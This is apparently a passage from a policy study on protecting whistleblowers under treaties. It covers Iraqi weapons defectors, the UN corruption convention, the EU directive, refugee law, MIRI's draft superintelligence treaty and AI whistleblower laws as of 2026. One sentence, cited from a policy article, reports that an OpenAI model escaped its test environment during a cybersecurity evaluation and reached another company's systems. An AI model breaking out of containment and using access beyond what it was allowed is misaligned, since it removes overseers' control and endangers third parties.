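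The bill also required a scientist to be willing to inform the American government, but only that he "may be willing" to inform the UN. A scientist who accepted would therefore have helped a country that was about to invade his own, which is much harder to defend as loyalty to a treaty than reporting to inspectors.

The bills did not help anyone leave Iraq either. In *U.S. Lures Iraqi Weapons Experts* (Shachtman, 2002), defence analyst Clark Murdock called getting out with a family "a tall order". David Kay, who had led UN nuclear inspections in Iraq in the early 1990s, did not expect a stream of defectors. He thought the offer of asylum could have gutted the programs back then if he had also been able to get the scientists out.

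A firm right of asylum could have been decisive for someone who did get out. The Iraqi nuclear engineer Muayad Naji reached Jordan in 1993, but the American embassy refused him a visa, and Iraqi agents killed him in Amman. This account comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in 1994 and said that American officials took a year to admit Hamza himself. If the account is accurate, Naji needed an embassy that had to admit him quickly, and neither American bill would have given him that.

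A right of asylum also gives people a reason to invent information. Blix told the inquiry that defectors who want a reward tend to say what they think their questioners want to hear. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, supplied the story of mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States used to argue for war. UN inspectors found no such laboratories, and he later admitted that he had made them up. The two senators' bill tried to screen out such people by requiring reliable information, but requiring an investigation to confirm a report first may leave an honest informant stranded in Amman. Admitting anyone in danger temporarily, and granting permanent residence only after inspectors had checked his information, would reduce both risks.

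## Treaties in force that protect people who report wrongdoing

Outside arms control, several treaties and laws protect people who report wrongdoing. The most widely accepted is the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which entered into force in 2005 and had 191 parties by August 2024. Its third chapter contains a criminalization clause and a clause on protecting people who report wrongdoing, but the second places a much weaker duty on governments.

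### A duty to consider

Article 15 of the corruption convention requires each party to make it a crime to bribe its officials or for them to take bribes. Under Article 33, as quoted in von Soehnen's *Whistle-blower protection and the implementation of article 33 of the United Nations* (2018), each party only "shall consider" protecting people from unjustified treatment when they report corruption to the competent authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A government that studies a protection law and rejects it has met its obligation, so Curran, in *International Human Rights Protections for Whistleblowers*, calls the article non-mandatory.

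The same chapter also has some weak criminal clauses. Parties must punish embezzlement by officials and the laundering of its proceeds, but they need only consider punishing bribery between private companies. The drafters generally used "consider" where governments would not accept a firm duty. They treated reporting by officials the same way in an earlier chapter, in a provision that *What is the UNCAC?*, a guide from the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, marks as non-mandatory.

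Witnesses get stronger protection than people who only report. Under Article 32, parties "shall" take appropriate measures, within their means, to protect people who testify about corruption. Von Soehnen, who works at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, points out that an informant may never have to testify if investigators find enough other evidence. The informant is then covered only by the weaker Article 33, although the risk of losing a job may be just as great. Article 37 extends the witness rules to offenders who cooperate, and states are to consider granting them immunity.

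*Whistleblower Protections and International Law*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, suggests that governments accepted a vague promise to informants because they wanted the convention's help in recovering stolen assets. This is plausible, but it explains the vagueness only if a firmer clause would have deterred them.

When parties reviewed each other's laws, about 70 per cent of the states reviewed received a recommendation on Article 33, according to von Soehnen. Some of these recommendations only asked a state to apply its existing law more effectively, and a state can satisfy Article 33 without having a law that protects people who report. The figure therefore doesn't show that 70 per cent of parties had protections too weak to satisfy the article, as the student review concludes.

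A more recent survey gives a rough idea of what states have enacted. Watson Robinson and Feinstein (2025), in *From Principle to Practice*, collected answers from 57 lawyers and civil society groups in 48 countries:

| Feature of national law | Countries out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Dedicated, comprehensive law | 21 |
| Provisions in other laws only | 17 |
| Informants may go straight to an outside authority | 21 |
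| Employer must disprove retaliation | about 18 |
| Explicit limits on abuse of confidentiality agreements | 3 |

Nobody independently verified the answers, and countries with active campaigners were probably more likely to take part. Thirteen of the 48 countries had passed new laws or reforms since 2023, but the convention did not necessarily cause them, since the survey also credits an EU directive.

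In December 2023 the parties adopted Resolution 10/8, their first on people who report wrongdoing. The text published by UNODC calls on states to let employees report to the authorities without first going through their employer, and encourages states to stop employers from using confidentiality agreements to punish people for reporting. It also invites states to interpret "good faith" as a reasonable belief that the information is true, whatever the informant's motives. This would protect an employee who reports a bribe out of spite but reasonably believes the report is true.

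Such resolutions are not binding. The next conference, in Doha in December 2025, adopted eleven, none devoted to informants, although campaigners had asked for a stronger resolution on them. According to the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026), Resolution 11/9 encourages confidential and anonymous reporting, but only of corruption linked to environmental crime. Resolution 11/2 may matter more, because it starts a new round of country reviews in 2027, beginning with the chapter that contains Article 33. Reviewers will also be able to look at how states apply their laws.

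### Firmer duties

The Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the EU, had already gone further in 1999. Article 9 of its *Civil Law Convention on Corruption* obliges each party to "provide in its internal law for appropriate protection" against unjustified sanctions.

The article covers only employees, whereas Article 33 of the UN convention covers "any person". The employees must have reasonable grounds to suspect corruption and must report it in good faith. The word "appropriate" leaves each parliament to decide how much protection is enough. Because this convention defines corruption as bribery and similar undue advantages, an employee who reported a dangerous product would have to rely on some other law. Far fewer states have joined it than the UN convention.

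An older treaty, the Termination of Employment Convention of 1982, bars employers from dismissing a worker for filing a complaint or taking part in proceedings over an alleged violation of the law, whether or not it involves corruption. Von Soehnen counted 36 parties in 2018. The treaty could already protect the colleague in the earlier example from dismissal if his country had joined it and made weapons work a crime, because his complaint would then concern a violation of national law. It would not stop his employer from demoting him or a prosecutor from charging him with betraying secrets.

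### The EU directive

The most detailed binding rules are in the European Union's 2019 directive on people who report breaches of EU law. The directive is not a treaty, but the EU's founding treaties oblige member states to achieve its results through their own laws. It covers listed fields such as public procurement, product safety, nuclear safety and the environment, and the EU has since extended it to AI. Member states may add other fields.

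An employee who reports under the directive has three channels:

- Employers with at least 50 workers must normally set up an internal channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the employee what they have done about it.
- Each state must designate authorities that accept reports from outside. The employee may go to them first.
- The employee may go public if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

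The directive protects informants who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it, even if it turns out to be wrong. It covers contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who work in the same field.

Its rule on the burden of proof may be the most useful for a drafter to copy. If a laboratory dismisses a technician a month after she reported a leak, she has to show that she made the report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the laboratory must prove that it had other, justified grounds. Without the presumption, she would have to prove her managers' motive, and most of the evidence would be in their files.

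The directive also shields her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, if she reasonably believed she had to reveal the information to expose the breach. An employment contract cannot waive her rights. Someone who reports to an EU institution gets the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority. This provision is the closest existing counterpart to a rule protecting reports to a treaty's verification agency.

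Most member states missed the December 2021 deadline for passing their laws. The European Commission took several to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2024 the court ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay, and in 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million. States that failed to legislate under the Chemical Weapons Convention have received letters and offers of help, but no fines.

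The Commission could not have used these powers over a secret weapons program. The directive does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or their laws on classified information. It also excludes reports on defence procurement unless specific EU rules cover them.

### A share of the fine

MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, requires states to prohibit violations and punish them severely enough to discourage more. It does not mention rewards for people who report violations, but the United States added them in the law that implements the treaty. Under that law, the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a court may pay up to half of a fine to the person whose information led to the conviction.

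The informants are usually engine-room crew, and many are foreigners. Ships must pass oily waste water through a separator and record what they discharge, but some crews pump it overboard through a bypass known as a "magic pipe". American prosecutors usually cannot charge a foreign ship for dumping on the high seas, so they charge it with bringing a false record book into an American port. A junior engineer's photograph of the pipe may be the best proof that the book is false.

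In 2007 the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group agreed to pay $37 million in penalties, and a court in Massachusetts awarded twelve crew members $437,500 each. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess*, a cruise ship registered in Bermuda, told British authorities that the ship had discharged oily waste off England, then left the ship in Southampton. The British passed his report to the US Coast Guard. The ship's owner, Princess Cruise Lines, later agreed to pay $40 million, and the engineer received a reward of about $1 million from the United States.

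The award matters because a sailor who reports his ship may never find work at sea again, and he may also have to stay in the United States for months as a witness. But it also gives him a reason to wait until the ship reaches an American port, instead of telling the captain early enough to stop the dumping. The judge can reduce or refuse an award, which limits some of this abuse, but it also means the sailor has to report before he knows what he will be paid.

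The scheme works because the polluter is a company with money whose ships have to visit the country that wants to prosecute it. A secret weapons laboratory stays out of reach of foreign prosecutors, and a government that had ordered the weapon would not fine itself. Leo Szilard's plan relied on that government to pay the reward. A fund that all the parties paid into in advance would be more reliable.

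### Does an informant qualify as a refugee?

Protection from an employer does little for someone whose own government wants to imprison them. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their country and have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. It does not list people who report wrongdoing, so most of them would have to show that their government was punishing them for a political opinion. People who cannot leave their country do not qualify at all, which was Mordechai Vanunu's difficulty.

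Courts disagree about whether reporting wrongdoing expresses a political opinion. In *Klinko v. Canada* (2000), a Ukrainian businessman was beaten after he and others made a formal complaint about corrupt officials. The Canadian authorities refused him refugee status, partly because Ukraine's government did not officially condone corruption. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning. It held that a political opinion can be any opinion on a matter in which "the machinery of state, government, and policy may be engaged", and that widespread official corruption was such a matter.

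An American appeals court took a narrower view in *Musabelliu v. Gonzales* (2006), which concerned an Albanian army officer who had complained of corruption in the army. The court rejected his claim. It distinguished people who campaign publicly against corruption, who may be expressing a political opinion, from those who complain to their superiors.

A secret weapon seems to fit the Canadian test better than a bribe does, because the weapon is state policy. The American reasoning would cause trouble for a treaty that asks people to report confidentially to an agency, since such a report looks more like an internal complaint than a campaign. An informant could strengthen his asylum claim by going to a newspaper instead, which most drafters want to avoid.

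He also has to show persecution. Punishment under an ordinary criminal law does not normally count, and a government will say it is enforcing its secrecy law as any other state would. He can answer that the sentence is excessive or that the real motive is political. The convention also excludes people seriously suspected of war crimes, which could bar a scientist who had knowingly supplied an army with poison gas.

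In 2015 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of members of national parliaments, issued a non-binding call for states to grant asylum "as far as possible under national law" to informants threatened with retaliation at home. The Harvard students' review proposes that an expert panel hear informants' complaints and that the UN refugee agency then speed up the asylum claims of those whose complaints succeed. A successful complaint would help show that an asylum claim was genuine, but some country would still have to admit the informant.

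Edward Snowden's case shows how few countries may be willing to give an informant asylum. In 2013 he gave journalists secret documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and the United States charged him under its Espionage Act. He asked more than twenty countries for asylum. Russia let him stay and made him a citizen in 2022. In October 2015 the European Parliament voted by 285 to 281 to urge EU members to protect him, but none offered him asylum. The review argues that his stay in Russia has allowed the United States to portray him as a Russian asset. The countries most willing to take an informant are often his own country's rivals, and accepting their help makes him look like a spy. If a treaty obliged every party to offer asylum, an informant could choose a neutral country.

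### The exception for secrets

Even generous protections for people who report wrongdoing usually exclude security secrets. An American federal employee may give the press unclassified information about wrongdoing, but must take classified information to a recipient with clearance. The American intelligence analyst Daniel Hale received a 45-month sentence for leaking documents on civilian deaths from drone strikes. In 2024 an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former army lawyer, to almost six years for giving a broadcaster documents about the war in Afghanistan.

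The exception exists partly because the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the directive could hardly have covered it. Governments also argue that a court cannot undo the harm once a secret is out, and that some of their secrets belong to allies. These are good reasons to control who receives a report, but weaker reasons to punish an employee who used a secure channel to reveal only the violation.

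Some European institutions have accepted this distinction. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called for laws that covered the armed forces and special services and protected informants from prosecution for breaching official secrecy. In 2014 the Council's governments agreed on a more cautious recommendation that allows special rules for security information. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee of Romania's intelligence service who had used a press conference to reveal illegal telephone tapping. His superiors had dismissed his concerns, and a Romanian court had given him a suspended sentence. The European Court found that the conviction violated his freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, which is a binding treaty.

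Such a judgment comes years after the punishment, and a government can get around it. In 2008 the same court ruled in favor of Iacob Guja, a Moldovan press officer dismissed for giving a newspaper letters that suggested political interference in a prosecution. His office reinstated him but dismissed him again within days, and in 2018 the court ruled in his favor a second time.

In an arms treaty, the exception would do little harm if a private company were making the weapon, because the project would not be a state secret. But if a defence ministry had ordered the work, the exception would remove protection in the cases where inspectors most need an informant. Drafters who copied Article 33 or the directive would therefore have to add a clause that overrides secrecy law, like the one in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention.

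Governments already trust the OPCW with confidential information, which weakens their objection to such a rule. The agency can lawfully receive secrets from a state, and it could receive a report from one of the state's employees under the same confidentiality rules. The state would lose only its control over what the agency learns, though a government hiding a weapon would be very reluctant to give that up.

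## A draft treaty against superintelligence with penalties, protection and asylum

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has drafted an agreement that would require states to punish researchers who do dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) research, and to protect and shelter people who report it. MIRI believes that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods.

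The draft treaty has two versions. The earlier one is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress, among others, had asked what legislation would help. The drafters admit in MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are "not well-versed in international law". The later version is an appendix to a November 2025 report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

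Both versions ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require monitoring of runs above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary*, companies had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit by 2025. States would also have to gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored buildings.

The versions differ most in who is in charge. The website's treaty is for all countries and creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority. The report's version starts as an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could join. These two would initially be the only members of the Executive Council and would have to agree on every decision.

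### Research as an offence

The report argues that limits on computing would not be enough. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. After five more years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹, and nobody would have to report the training run. The drafters therefore want to restrict research that reduces the computing needed for training, which means restricting what individual people work on. The Harvard Sussex draft on chemical and biological weapons did not cover research at all.

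Article VIII of the website version restricts research on better AI chips, on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and on any improvement in the methods behind the most advanced models that would make them more capable or cheaper to develop. A student's paper on a slightly more efficient training method would count. The report's version restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification, and it expressly permits work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. In both versions, an international body classifies restricted research as either controlled, which states must monitor, or banned, which they must prevent.

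Article IX requires each state to have an agency that penalizes researchers and organizations for restricted research, and to pass the statutes this requires. It is only loosely a criminalization clause, because the penalties must be proportionate and severe enough to deter, but the article does not specify that they must be criminal. A state might therefore try to impose only fines. The report's commentary cites harsher models, including the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorized disclosures with fines and imprisonment, and also mentions treason.

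The clause has other gaps:

- Read literally, it punishes all restricted research, including the controlled kind that Article VIII allows. This is presumably a slip.
- It does not clearly cover an executive who orders a banned training run using methods that everyone already knows, because that is not research. The website's article on training tells states to ban such runs but does not mention penalties.
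- It refers to "domestic researchers", and unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention it does not expressly require a state to punish its citizens for what they do abroad. A researcher could move to a country outside the agreement. The drafters would deal with that country through sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI facilities.

Under the chemical treaty, a chemist's guilt depends largely on what the chemical is for. Under Article VIII of the draft treaty, it depends on what the research would achieve, which a researcher may not know until the experiment is over. Article IX requires each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", but it does not guarantee that a researcher who reports one will go unpunished.

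Under the website's version, any AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorization also "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That is a sensible rule for judging a state, but if a parliament copied it into a criminal statute, prosecutors would not have to prove that defendants had that aim.

Another problem is that the offence would keep changing. Under the website's version, the head of the agency could redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, so a lawful project could become unlawful overnight. The change would last thirty days before the council had to approve it. National chemical weapons laws have the opposite problem, since many have not kept up with changes to the treaty's strictest list. A statute that referred to the agency's current list would keep up, but courts would probably require that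 researchers get fair notice of each change.

The most far-reaching proposal is a footnote in both versions, which suggests that states might expand crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The International Criminal Court can now try such crimes only when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so its members, which do not include the United States or China, would have to amend its statute. The wording would also not cover most of the people the drafters worry about, because they believe that superintelligence would benefit everyone.

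### Watching the researchers

Article IX proposes checking for banned research by interviewing people who used to do it or who work in neighbouring fields, placing auditors inside high-risk organizations, and monitoring researchers' employment. The website's version also proposed monitoring their "whereabouts", but the report dropped that word.

The report estimates how many people this might affect. It counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and a few hundred people who are critical to the most advanced work. Around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and about a million work for the main chip companies. The drafters think it may be feasible to follow a significant share of the top researchers, and would rather monitor chip companies than their employees.

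The report's main precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. This precedent supports paying researchers more than it supports monitoring them, since the scientists had a reason to take part. The report recommends such incentives because the agreement would put many researchers out of work, but Article IX does not provide any.

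The interviews have also changed. On the website, the international agency conducts them. In the report, American and Chinese officials conduct them, and the researcher's home state may oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". An American engineer would probably welcome this oversight if Chinese officials were asking about her work. But these interviews have the same weakness as those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the employee's government may also attend.

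Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", such as the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. The comparison may well be right about the world as a whole, but Article IX gives a researcher on the list no way to challenge the monitoring and sets no date when it ends. A government that was violating the treaty would also have a register of the people most likely to report it.

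### What an informant would get

Article X protects "Covered Whistleblowers", people who in good faith give the international body or any member state credible information about an actual or planned violation, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. It also covers relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the report.

States must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, imprisonment, restriction of movement and "civil or criminal actions". Contract terms that would stop someone from reporting are void. Mistreating an informant or revealing their identity without authorization violates the agreement.

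The report keeps the asylum clause, under which states offer informants and their families "asylum or humanitarian protection", safe-conduct travel documents and help with secure transit. The only change is that the website's "shall offer", the usual treaty wording, has become "offer", the form the report uses for most of its obligations.

The closest earlier text is the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, in the 2007 version that the United Nations circulated:

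| Question | Model nuclear convention | MIRI's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for individuals | Crimes listed in the treaty itself; states must try, extradite or surrender the accused | States set penalties for restricted research, criminal or not |
| Reporting | A duty | Allowed and protected, but no duty |
| Secrecy | Duty to report overrides security laws and contracts | Contract terms void; prosecution for reporting banned |
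| Appeal | To the agency, whose decision is final | None |
| Reward | Council may pay (not agreed) | "Incentives" mentioned, no payment |
| Informants who took part | Agency may exempt those who confess first | Nothing |
| Asylum | A right in all other member states for those in danger | Asylum or other protection, for families too |
| Travel | Nothing | Travel documents and secure transit |

MIRI's drafts give informants stronger protection when they want to leave their country. If Israel and Norway had both been members, Article X would have required Norway to give travel papers to Mordechai Vanunu, the Israeli nuclear technician, and Israel's ban on his travel would arguably have been a forbidden restriction of movement. The drafts do not settle whether a state may restrict an informant's travel to protect secrets he has not revealed. Israel gave this reason for its ban.

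The drafters accept that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to make clear that people persecuted for reporting AI violations qualify as refugees. They also cite two American precedents for admitting people with sensitive knowledge, a 1949 law for up to a hundred defectors a year and a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for Soviet scientists. Both laws served the United States, and neither required anyone to have reported a treaty breach.

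The most serious omission is protection for informants who took part in the violation. Scher and colleagues expect people on secret projects to come forward because they fear superintelligence, but anyone who did so would be admitting to restricted research. The ban on retaliatory criminal action would stop a state from charging them for the report, but probably not for the research it described.

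Without an appeal, an informant whose government punished him would depend on another state taking up his case. The Executive Council could then order extra monitoring, make the offending state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. In the website's version of the treaty, a majority of the Council's 15 members could take these measures. In the report's version, the Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts unanimously, so either could block a finding that it had mistreated its own informant.

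The drafters are undecided about paying informants. Their notes on Article IX mention financial incentives and refer the reader to Article X, which provides none. The notes on Article X explain that states might hesitate because payment could look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

### Two rivals and one informant

Asylum would raise the same suspicion. If the United States and China were the only members, an engineer from one who reported a secret training run could find asylum only in the other, and would look like a defector at home. The host country would also gain a skilled researcher who knew its rival's methods, so it would have a reason to encourage reports, true or false. The website's treaty has less of this problem because an informant could choose a neutral country.

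The report makes things worse by adding a paragraph on verification by the two powers themselves. The international body must pass everything it receives to both governments and "does not filter or withhold information". The same article also requires it to protect informants' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities is an exception to the general one, but the Chinese engineer would be risking his freedom on that argument. The drafts allow him to report anonymously, but if only a dozen people knew about the training run, his government might work out who had spoken from the information alone. He could instead go straight to the Americans, but that would look even more like spying.

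This could be fixed fairly easily. The paragraph could exempt anything that might identify an informant, and the agreement could require several neutral countries to join before it takes effect.

In a follow-up post, Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition and discusses former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. On that view, an informant serves both countries, because a superintelligence built in secret would also endanger the government that built it. This is a reasonable answer if both governments believe it. But informants need protection most when one government has stopped believing it and started cheating, and that government would treat them as traitors.

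### Where the line falls

Many researchers would object first to the vagueness of Article VIII. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, the report's first author, acknowledges how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Under the report's proposal, an international division would interpret the categories and answer researchers' questions, much as an American agency decides every day which nuclear information is secret. That would help a good deal if researchers who relied on the division's answers were protected from punishment, but the draft treaty does not protect them. The Harvard Sussex draft's defence of reasonable belief would suit this offence well.

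American law poses another obstacle. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even by someone outside the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. It might have done so after 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint", meaning a ban imposed before publication, which American courts very rarely allow. A treaty cannot override the Constitution. Congress could probably punish someone for running a banned experiment more easily than for publishing an idea. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start with the funding and publication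 of research.

The drafters chose to restrict people partly because few have the necessary skills. They also judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not clearly seem able to advance the research much by themselves. That judgment is out of date, since AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. As that share rises, a secret project needs fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people whom penalties could deter or who could report the project.

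### Other drafts

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote an earlier and much shorter draft treaty that would also ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. It requires civilian AI developers to share evidence of dangerous development and suspected violations, a duty that MIRI's drafts lack. The duty does not cover developers in military projects, who may be the only people to know of a government's violation. States must set up "appropriate protections" for people who report to the state concerned or to a trusted international body. Each government would decide what was appropriate, as under the Council of Europe's civil law convention on corruption. The draft has no asylum clause and does not mention punishing individuals. Miotti (2026) was still calling for a treaty in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

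Some legislators have not waited for a treaty. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban its development permanently and pause work on advanced AI until regulations were in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). This would set the maximum sentence that Article IX leaves open. But if only the United States passed such a law, a researcher could continue the work in a country where it was legal, and that country would have no matching offence on which to extradite her.

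## Whether an AI agreement could bind employees directly

The American bill to ban superintelligence would send violators to prison, but Congress has not passed it. The AI laws in force in Europe and the United States in December 2026 place duties and fines on companies. Where they single out employees, they protect those who report problems. An agreement meant to bind staff could build on these protections, but it would have to set the punishments itself.

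### The law in December 2026

The EU directive protecting people who report breaches of EU law has applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Until then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, confidentiality was the main safeguard for anyone who used the European Commission's new reporting tool. The Commission is to give informants feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Some member states may be slow to apply the directive to AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

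On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained formal powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Its powers apply to providers, the Act's term for those who develop models and put them on the market. A provider can be a natural person, so the Commission could in principle fine a programmer who released a large model alone, but it cannot fine an engineer for work she did as a provider's employee.

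California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It forbids them to punish employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the report, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments. To be protected, a report must concern either a breach of the act or a danger that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The act lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, but nothing from its employees. New York and Illinois now also have laws on the most advanced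 models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover many more people. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest proposal because it protects staff who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. They give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, current law might not have protected her.

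In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has its own protections. Congress had passed none of these by early December. They would restrain employers but would not punish an employee for building a dangerous model.

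Congress's main bills on the models themselves also target companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would let the government block dangerous models, and rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "civil penalties for violations" of that bill and does not mention criminal penalties.

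AI staff are already subject to a criminal law that protects their employers' secrets. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, and they later added charges of economic espionage for China's benefit. An American engineer today therefore faces more legal risk for telling a foreign body about a reckless training run than for carrying out the run.

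### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a declaration on AI safety, known as the Paris Call. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six countries and ten companies.

The Paris Call puts no duty on employees, not even to report, and sets no penalties for them. The governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" to employees and others who have good reason to worry about systemic risks, and who should not be punished at work or in court for using them. The companies only "recognize" the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers.

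The declaration is not a treaty, so it does not require any parliament to pass a law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States and China did not. A safety researcher in San Francisco may therefore work for a signatory while her own government has not promised to protect her. She could use a reporting channel in Paris or London, but France and Britain cannot stop an American employer from dismissing her or an American prosecutor from charging her.

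### Knowing where the line is

A binding agreement between states would reach employees through a criminal statute in each member state, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. For that statute to work, staff must be able to tell when they are breaking it. Under the Convention's general purpose criterion, whether work with a chemical is prohibited depends largely on its purpose. A purpose test would work badly for AI, because the people who train a dangerous model usually mean to build a useful one.

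Most proposals therefore limit the computing used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of these proposals, explains that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and that outsiders can detect and count computing because it needs physical chips from a concentrated industry. The table shows how long 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach some of the limits if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak.

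| Operations | Where the limit appears | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Lower limit in Miotti's draft treaty | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act (extra duties, no ban) | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 (extra duties, no ban) | 289 days |

An engineer who knows the number of chips and the schedule can quickly calculate the total computing used in a training run, but would find it harder to know what to include. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether to count the computing used to refine and run a model after its main training, which can be substantial. A company could also divide a run into parts and tell each team only about its own.

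The limit would also have to fall as training methods improve. Miotti's draft has governments reassess it at least once a year, while two other researchers quoted in the review want revisions as often as every couple of months. At that pace, a 29-day run could become criminal partway through. A statute could instead apply the limit in force on the first day, though companies would then hurry to start large runs before each revision.

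Critics of limits on computing point out that it is only a rough measure of danger. That is a serious weakness in a safety policy but a tolerable one in a criminal law, because people can obey a rough limit, as drivers do with speed limits. Limits on capabilities would be worse for staff, since an engineer can check a bound on inputs before she starts but can check a bound on capabilities only when the model exists. One campaign group, PauseAI, includes expected capabilities in its proposed limit and admits that they are hard to predict. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let a federal body set bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development.

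### Prosecuting work the government wants

A government that orders a forbidden weapon does not prosecute the people who make it, and the same would be true of a secret military AI project. But private companies build most of the strongest models, largely to sell them. A government that had accepted a limit might be willing to prosecute a company that broke it to get ahead of a rival. Criminal law would therefore reach more of the likely violations in AI than it does in chemical weapons.

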